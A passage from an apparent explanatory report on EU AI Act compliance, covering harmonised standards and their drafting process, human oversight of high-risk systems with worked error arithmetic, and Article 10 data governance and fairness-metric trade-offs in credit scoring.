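In the 2024 text, Article 63 goes further by allowing microenterprises (companies with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets) to meet some elements of Article 17 in a simplified way. It requires the Commission to specify those elements in guidelines. In its November 2025 Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to extend this option to all small and medium-sized enterprises. A company with fewer than 250 staff should therefore read the amended Article 63 before it builds a full quality management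 system.

The lighter regime concerns only the company's organisation, so a small provider's exam scorer has to be as accurate and as open to oversight as a large provider's. The provider can also follow only parts of EN 18286, since Article 40 applies to standards "or parts thereof", as the European Commission noted in its 2025 request. The presumption then covers only those parts.

### The other standards

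The table combines the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, with later information on citation. No other standard appears to have been published since the European Parliament's October update. "In development" can mean anything from an early committee draft to a text awaiting its final vote. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

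| Subject | Article | Standard | Stage, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Managing bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
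| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | No separate standard in the Luxembourg list | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

The Luxembourg list includes only about half of JTC 21's 35 projects, so work on robustness may well be under way in one of the others. Some lists number the parts of prEN 18229 differently. The committee is also preparing technical reports, including an overview of all these standards and a checklist for risk management, but technical reports do not give a presumption of conformity.

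The standards are coming out in an awkward order for providers. EN 18286 requires a company to choose a method for meeting each requirement, but the methods that would give it a presumption of conformity do not exist yet. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 also takes its definitions of risk and harm from prEN 18228, which was still a working draft at the time.

### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025, the standards were so late that the boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two measures the boards adopted on 14–16 October. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. Drafters would address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

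Experts outside the small group had good grounds to object, because after years of shared drafting they would receive a nearly finished text "for information and final comments". Leaving comments for the next version is more serious, because an expert could point out a real error during the enquiry and the standard could still be published with it. If the Commission then cited the standard, providers that followed the faulty clause would have a presumption of conformity until a corrected version replaced it.

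CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that each draft would still go to the working groups, and that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. It also said it had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of haste, because people can comment but the drafters don't have to act on the comments before publication. The Commission's review remains a safeguard, and it will have to be stricter for any standard that skips the vote.

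EN 18286 seems to have gone through the ordinary formal vote. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026. With a few weeks of that quarter left, EN 18286 is the only one published from the Commission's list of subjects, so the shortcut has saved less time than the boards hoped.

### When a private standard becomes part of EU law

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that sell the standards they write. This was less controversial when standards dealt with bolts and building materials. Two judgments of the Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as purely private documents.

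In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in 2016, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised European standard because the standard was part of EU law. A builder had sued its supplier after the rock fill under a Dublin youth centre swelled and cracked the floors. The fill had to meet Irish rules based on the standard, so the Irish Supreme Court referred the question of interpretation to the Court of Justice. A private body had written the standard, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and publication of the standard's reference in the Official Journal gave it legal effects. By the same reasoning, the Court has been able to interpret EN 18286 since October 2026.

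*Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), from 2024, concerned access to harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four of them, mostly on toys, and the Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court ruled against the Commission, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

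The European Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law. EN 18286 is still on sale, but anyone should now be able to ask the Commission for access to it. A rejected job applicant, for instance, could find out without buying the standard what procedures the maker of the CV sorter was supposed to have.

The parties still disagree about drafts and minutes. The Commission argues that a standard has no legal effect before citation, so the judgment does not apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists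 of participants. The Commission's argument is legally coherent, but in practice it gives the public a right to read the standard only when it is too late to influence that version.

Some critics would prefer to keep political questions away from standards bodies altogether. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that a Commission scrutiny board check new product laws to make sure they do not delegate lawmaking. Because the check would apply only to new laws, it comes too late for the AI Act.

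### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot check this, because JTC 21 does not publish its minutes or its experts' affiliations. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, with published affiliations and declarations of interest.

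The group had put similar questions to the Commission a few months earlier. The Commission replied, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that participants must respect. But the Commission later explained to the Ombudsman that the code also forbids participants to reveal who else took part, or whom they work for, when they use information from outside the official minutes.

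The same reply includes some evidence against the claim of dominance. In a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group that drafted EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

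This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the full results of the questionnaire are on a platform that requires a login. Outsiders can't see how many experts answered or whether "independents" includes consultants with corporate clients. The platform records only which national organisation appointed each expert, and the Commission has no official statistics. Even a full headcount would not measure influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. EU grants help to narrow this gap in resources. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but the money has to cover standards of every kind, not just AI.

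The Commission rejected the expert-group rules, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a reasonable objection to a ban, but not to publishing affiliations, since a company's engineer could declare an employer and keep drafting. The Commission's only response on publishing affiliations was that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, but a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales of a standard.

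CEN and CENELEC defended their procedure in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their rules keep working documents within the participating bodies, but every draft goes to a public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

### The Ombudsman's decision

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies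 for more transparent procedures.

The decision changes nothing for a provider that uses EN 18286, because the Ombudsman has no power to annul a citation and did not question this one. Her suggestions for the standards still in development are not binding, but the Commission has some leverage over CEN and CENELEC if it wants to act on them. It gives them grants for the AI standards, and its request already obliges them to report every six months on who is taking part. It could ask them to publish those reports with the experts' affiliations.

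## Human oversight: from Article 14 to a reviewer at a desk

Human oversight under Article 14 is one of the requirements for which EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity. The overseer is often an official or a recruiter with a long queue of cases and a few minutes for each. Rules can determine what this person sees on the screen, which controls they can use and how much training they get first. Rules can't guarantee that decisions improve, and researchers who have measured this have often found less improvement than they had hoped.

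### What the provider has to build

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A provider can build measures into the system before sale, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a system that checks benefit claims, a built-in measure would be a screen that shows the claimant's documents beside the recommendation, while a measure for the deployer would be a rule that a second official looks at every refusal.

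Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
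- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The last two items are fairly easy to check, because a tester can try to override a result or stop the system. Understanding and interpretation are harder to check, though a provider can at least ask a sample of users what they think a score of 0.7 means. The strangest item is the one on automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. The provider only has to enable people to be aware of it. A lenient authority might accept a warning on the login screen, even though people who know about a bias can still have it.

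Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for this problem as asymmetric. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer sets the workload and decides whether reviewers get into trouble for often disagreeing with the machine.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

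The word "separately" matters because a second check can catch far more false matches when it is independent of the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If the two judge independently, both will confirm only about 1 per cent. If the second checker can see the first one's verdict, or the same high similarity score sways them both, the figure could stay close to 10 per cent. Requiring both to confirm a match also means that more true matches are rejected. If each checker rejects 10 per cent of them, two independent checkers will between them reject 19 per cent.

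The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most obvious users of this technology, so the exception could make the rule much less effective in practice.

### What the deployer has to organise

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the people a deployer assigns to oversight must have the necessary competence, authority, training and support. Deployers must implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated, but they remain free to organise their own staff and resources. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use.

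Neither article mentions time per case, so an office can give a trained and fully authorised reviewer 20 files a day or 200. Checking 1,000 files takes one person about 83 hours at five minutes a file and about 17 hours at one minute, which gives a manager a reason to prefer the shorter check. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, and the Commission could say so in its guidelines on Article 26.

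Reviewers can also have less authority in practice than the rules give them. A reviewer who has to write a page of reasons for every override, and nothing for an acceptance, will probably accept more of the system's outputs.

### What the draft standard adds

The public enquiry on prEN 18229-3, the draft standard on oversight, closed in October 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) shows that in February the drafting committee still had oversight in one document with logging and transparency. The committee had reviewed the last requests for changes in January and sent that version to the Commission. It later gave oversight its own part. The oversight guide from the Spanish supervisor AESIA (2025) refers to the older, combined draft.

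The standard is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's public preview, shows several subjects that Article 14 leaves out or barely touches:

- Reaction time: the draft has a subclause on the timeframe for reacting, and another on cases where a person can't technically intervene in real time.
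- Overload: it treats "overload and conflict" as part of risk management, which is the nearest it comes in its headings to the problem of 200 files a day.
- Types of oversight: it distinguishes reviewing results afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds and monitoring continuously.
- Measures left to the deployer: it sets conditions for relying on them and has a subclause on limits to residual risk.
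- Biometric matches: it covers technical ways to block unreviewed matches and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent.

It also has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing a result. The distinction is useful because a benefits officer who disregards a recommendation before deciding needs a different function from one who has to undo a payment stop that took effect last week.

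The most promising heading is "Testing for automation bias", because the Act requires only awareness of this bias. But the heading does not show how demanding the test is, and it covers only excessive trust in the system, when reviewers can also reject good advice. If the final standard requires only that test, a provider could pass it with reviewers who overrule the system far too often.

Separately, ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 42105, which Portail Qualité lists as guidance on human oversight. A company may find it helpful, but it is not on the list of standards meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 14.

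### What researchers have found about overseers

Doubts about human oversight are older than the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. He concluded that most research suggested people could not reliably do what these policies required. He also argued that the policies made matters worse, because an agency could defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who checked it, and blame that official when something went wrong.

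Later findings are more mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors, but reports that training overseers and showing them confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers who wanted the Act to require tests of oversight cited British child welfare experts who corrected faulty algorithmic advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

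The experiment closest to the Act's concerns comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public, acting as applicants, had added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if the chosen person had done well.

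About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

The professionals followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, while the generic system turned it into a preference for men. The generic system also shifted their choices against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce nationality bias.

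Yet the professionals didn't follow either system very closely. Even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The result is worse than either problem alone, because the professionals rejected much of the useful advice and still adopted some of the discrimination.

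The experiment is limited because adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job. The researchers also had no separate data to test their systems on, so the advice may have been better here than it would be for new applicants. And the professionals were choosing with advice, not checking a decision that a machine had already made. But they had a warning and an explanation, roughly what a provider might offer under Article 14(4), and still did not prevent the discrimination. The Joint Research Centre concludes in its own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

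In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people were much more willing to follow the AI's suggestions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates for interview, and their choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, which may explain some of the difference, because people seem to have nothing to lose by following a suggestion when nothing else separates two candidates. A provider therefore can't assume that its customers' reviewers will err in one direction.

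### A thousand benefit files

Simple arithmetic shows why the direction matters. Suppose a system flags 1,000 benefit files as overpaid and is wrong about 100 of them. A reviewer checks them all. She is trained, has an override button and full authority, and has been warned about automation bias. She corrects 40 of the 100 errors but also overturns 45 of the 900 correct results. Her review increases the number of errors from 100 to 105, even though every measure on the list was in place.

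Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. When nine results are correct for every wrong one, the share of wrong results she corrects must be more than nine times the share of correct results she overturns. She corrects 40 per cent of wrong results and overturns 5 per cent of correct ones, a ratio of eight, so her review slightly increases the number of errors.

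| Situation | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct results overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| She catches more errors | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| She overturns fewer correct results | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| She approves everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Better system, same reviewer | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |
| Worse system, same reviewer | 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
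| She sees only 200 doubtful files, with 60 of the errors | 100 | 24 | 7 | 83 |

The same reviewer helps with a bad system but triples the errors of a very good one. An arrangement that worked at launch can therefore become harmful after the provider improves the model, even if nobody in the office changes anything.

Sending her only the doubtful files also helps, and gives her five times as long for each. But she then cannot catch the 40 errors in the other 800 files, however competent she is. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, makes the same general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. The study did not test the reviewers themselves.

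Some errors are worse than others, however, so an office should count each kind separately and check whether one group of claimants suffers most of them. In the original example, the review cuts the number of people wrongly accused of being overpaid from 100 to 60, but misses 45 real overpayments. Many people would accept that trade-off, and Article 14 is about risks to people's rights, not the total number of mistakes. If the system decided claims instead, some of the 45 could be people who lose a benefit that the system had correctly granted.

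Researchers who model such arrangements usually have to assume how good the reviewers are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates food-benefit checks in the United States, in which AI flags possible errors and people correct them. The standard assumption is that reviewers fix 80 per cent of the real errors flagged. When the simulated reviewers fixed only 60 per cent, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors by reviewing AI-flagged cases alone, and 24 did so by adding ordinary review. A simulation can show how much the reviewers' success rate matters, but measuring that rate requires observing real reviewers.

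### Judging an arrangement by its results

Breast cancer screening offers an example of a thorough test. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that arrangement or one with AI. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

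The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The researchers set out to show that screening with AI was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and they did, since the plausible range ran from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the difference as a 12 per cent reduction, but it could be due to chance. The evidence on detection is stronger. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. An earlier analysis found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent with AI.

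This is far better evidence than a list of oversight measures because it shows what happened to the patients, but it comes from one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. Screening is also unusually well suited to such a trial because missed cancers tend to come to light eventually, whereas a person who wrongly loses a benefit and doesn't appeal may never appear in any statistics.

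The trial also doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed, because it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it and had no group with AI alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) has the same limitation. It studied people who check whether creditors have met the requirements for winning a case against a debtor who never responded. With an AI assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they needed over 25 per cent less time for each requirement. Those gains are a good reason to buy the assistant, but to find out whether human oversight works, a provider also needs to know how the system would have done without the person.

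In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three levels of ambition: a person may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. The reviewer in the original example detects errors, but her own mistakes cancel out the benefit. Gaube and colleagues also point out that some problems are visible only in aggregate. A recruiter who sees one pair of applicants at a time can't tell that the system has favoured men all month, so someone else has to look at the totals.

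### What guidance can settle, and the cost of testing the rest

Guidance can settle much before anyone runs a test, through requirements that an inspector can check in an afternoon. It can require a working override and stop function, training on the system's known weaknesses, and written authority for reviewers to disagree with the system without penalty. It can also require the deployer to set a minimum time per case and to stop assigning files when reviewers fall behind.

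It could also say more about when to override, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for. A sensible rule for the benefits office would be for a reviewer to overturn a result when she has relevant information the system lacked, such as a letter from the claimant's doctor, and to record that reason. This might reduce the number of correct results she overturns. Only a test with real reviewers and the real system can show whether that number would fall from 45 to 18 or stay at 45 even with reasons recorded.

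The obvious objection is cost. Few companies can run a trial with 100,000 people, and even the benefits example would be expensive to test. With 1,000 files, a rise from 100 errors to 105 could easily be chance. To be reasonably sure of an effect that small, the office would need more than 10,000 files with known right answers. A procedural minimum is cheap and rules out the worst arrangements. A reviewer with no override button corrects none of the 100 errors, and one with ten seconds per file probably corrects very few.

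The objection is a good argument for having the minimum, but a weaker one for stopping there. Only small differences need a very large test to detect. If the errors fell from 100 to 78, a test with 1,000 files would usually be enough to show that the review was helping. Green would not let a government agency use an algorithm without evidence that the proposed oversight works. That is probably too strict for a tool that sorts routine letters, but reasonable for one that can stop somebody's income.

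The cost also depends on who does the testing. A provider can test its screen and instructions once, with people similar to its customers' staff, and spread the expense over every sale. A deployer can then add some files that have already been decided, including a few with known errors, to the ordinary queue and check how its own reviewers handle them. It should repeat this after a major update, because reviewers who improved the old version's results may make a more accurate version's results worse.

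## Data quality and bias: from Article 10 to a training set

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one, so relying on human reviewers to catch bias is risky. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to look for bias earlier, in the data they use to build and test a system, and to take "appropriate" measures against it. But neither the Act nor the Omnibus specifies how to measure bias, as *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out. That choice falls to providers, standards bodies and ultimately the courts that interpret EU equality law.

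### What Article 10 requires

A company that makes credit-scoring software typically trains a model on records of old loans, tunes it on a second set of records and tests it on a third. Article 10 covers all three sets. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes the eight subjects that the company's data governance must cover:

- design choices, such as whether to predict one missed payment or a full default
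- how the company collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection
- preparation, including labelling, cleaning and updating
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent
- whether enough suitable data are available
- possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination
- appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
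- gaps that prevent compliance, and how to close them

The item on assumptions matters a great deal in lending, though it is easy to skip. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its repayment records cover only the applicants it accepted, while the model has to score everyone who applies. If the lender used to refuse most people from one district, the training data will contain few examples of people there who repaid. The model may then refuse applicants from that district too, which would leave the same gap in the next training set. Article 10 places special emphasis on feedback loops of this kind.

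Article 10 also sets standards for the data themselves. The data must be complete and accurate "to the best extent possible", but this qualifier does not apply to the requirement that they represent the people concerned. A lender can excuse some missing income figures by showing that it tried to find them, but it cannot excuse unrepresentative data in the same way. A combination of data sets can meet the requirements, so a lender with few young borrowers of its own could add a credit bureau's records.

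Article 10(4) adds that the data must take account of the place and setting in which the provider intends the system to be used, and of how people behave there. A credit-scoring model trained on salaried borrowers in Vienna may work badly for seasonal workers in the Algarve, even if the Vienna records contain no mistakes.

A training set that matches the population's proportions can still contain too few records from a small group. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) discusses commercial face-analysis systems that failed disproportionately for darker-skinned women, mainly because the data contained too few of their faces. A lender may likewise need to collect more records from a minority than that group's share of applicants would suggest. Article 10's phrase "sufficiently representative" leaves room for this, though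 a provider should explain why it did so.

### Sensitive data and the new Article 4a

A lender can't check whether its scorer disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing or estimating which applicants belong to it. EU data protection law generally prohibits using "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can test for differences by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

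The Act already had an exception for this problem in Article 10(5). The European Parliament and Council of the European Union moved it to a new Article 4a and widened it. The provider of a high-risk system may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
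2. The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the provider controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
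6. The provider's processing records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

An inspector could check the access log and the deletion date fairly quickly, but would find it much harder to check whether other data would have been enough. In June 2025 Davenport, who leads the working group on the data standards, reported that the group was not standardising these conditions. One reason was that they attach to a permission, not a requirement, and another was that the committee didn't know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". A careful provider would try synthetic or anonymised data first and record where the test fell short.

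The ban on access by other parties could also cause problems. Read strictly, it would stop a bank from giving data on its customers' ethnicity to the scorer's developer or an outside auditor, even if they were best able to find the fault. The deletion rule is awkward too, because bias can return after an update and the provider may then have to collect the data again.

Article 4a now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, on the same conditions. The bank could therefore run the test itself. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union give the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias can exclude people from a service even if the tool is not high-risk. The extension creates no duty to test, so the bank can choose not to, but Article 10 requires the scorer's provider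 to look for bias.

### What the draft standards add

Two of the unfinished standards, prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on managing bias, deal with Article 10. According to ETUC, experts reviewed both at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and hoped to send them to the Commission by 15 June. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* mentions a five-week spring consultation on a working draft of the bias standard, during which the trade unions proposed more guidance on reducing bias.

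According to CEN, the dataset draft defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The June 2025 version, as Davenport outlines it, covers a dataset from planning through labelling and release to retirement. The draft should help a lender establish, for example, that 4 per cent of its income fields are empty, but the lender would still have to decide whether that is acceptable for its purpose.

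The bias draft had clauses on how bias appears, how to assess it, and how to reduce it or limit its effects, but none of the headings refers to a maximum gap between groups. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the subclause on measures of bias. A technical report from CEN-CENELEC, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), has separate subclauses for four measures of fairness and puts "acceptance criteria" in the inception stage of a project, when a developer would have to set them. Like the other documents on bias already available, it is not a harmonised standard. *Standardised bias?* describes two of the others as technical recommendations or specifications.

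The final standards will therefore probably require providers to document at least three choices: how complete and representative the data must be, which measure of bias to use, and how large a difference between groups to accept.

The scope of the draft standard on bias is also a concern. CEN describes it as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", but Article 10 defines the relevant biases by their likely effect on people, whatever the provider wanted. Referring to the specification makes engineering sense, since a credit scorer has to distinguish between applicants somehow. However, a lender whose specification accepted a high refusal rate for one ethnic group should not be able to treat that rate as outside the standard, and the drafters should make this clear.

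### Two groups of loan applicants

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. If it lent to everyone, 20 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B would default. The scorer flags risky applicants, and the bank refuses them. In both groups, the scorer flags 60 per cent of the people who would default, and half of the people it flags would default. A flagged applicant is therefore equally likely to default in either group, which seems fair.

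In group A, 200 people would default, and the scorer flags 120 of them. Only half of its flags are correct, so it also wrongly refuses 120 of the 800 people who would have repaid, or 15 per cent. In group B, it flags 60 of the 100 defaulters and wrongly refuses 60 of the 900 good payers, or 6.7 per cent. A good payer in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group B.

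The same counting works for any group and gives a general formula:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group that would default.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged people who would default.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of defaulters whom the scorer flags.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom it wrongly flags.

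The formula follows from counting flags in a group of N people. The scorer correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of good payers it flags. Dividing by the total number of good payers, (1 − p) × N, gives the FPR, and N cancels out. The result is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15 for group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.067 for group B. When the bank fixes PPV and TPR at the same values for both groups, the false positive rates must differ because the base rates do.

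*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) described this relationship during a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have had equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

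Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They considered three conditions: a score of 30 per cent should mean a 30 per cent risk in each group, people who would default should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who would repay. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scorer predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those cases. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a loan officer would not avoid the conflict.

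### Why a list of steps cannot pick the measure

The bank could equalise something else. The table shows what might happen if it kept the same scorer but treated the two groups' scores differently. The figures outside the original row are invented, but a single scorer could produce all of them.

| What the bank equalises | Applicants refused (A / B) | Precision (A / B) | Defaulters caught (A / B) | Good payers refused (A / B) |
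|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and defaulters caught (original) | 240 / 120 | 50% / 50% | 60% / 60% | 15% / 6.7% |
| Good payers refused, by being more lenient with A | 133 / 120 | 60% / 50% | 40% / 60% | 6.6% / 6.7% |
| Both error rates, by scoring B less accurately | 240 / 195 | 50% / 31% | 60% / 60% | 15% / 15% |
| Total refusals | 180 / 180 | 56% / 40% | 50% / 72% | 10% / 12% |

If the bank were more lenient with group A, it would refuse 67 fewer good payers but lend to 40 more people who default. Scoring group B less accurately would make both error rates equal, but it would help no one in group A, and 75 more good payers in group B would be refused loans. Someone might favor equal refusals if they think the recorded default rates reflect past injustice, for instance because lenders charged group A higher interest and so caused some of the defaults.

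A checklist can require the bank to calculate every column, but it can't determine which column matters most, because that depends on who should bear the harm from the scorer's mistakes and on how the scores are used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while equalising false positives is more important for a decision to detain someone. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs scores that mean the same in each group.

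If providers are free to choose any fairness measure, they can pick whichever one makes their system look fair, which *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) calls "fairness hacking". The bank could advertise equal precision without mentioning that it wrongly refuses good payers in group A more than twice as often.

### What EU equality law adds

Equality law does not supply the missing number either. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) argues that the Act regulates bias as a technical matter and leaves the legal assessment of discrimination to existing equality rules. Those rules restrict the bank's choices, but they apply case by case.

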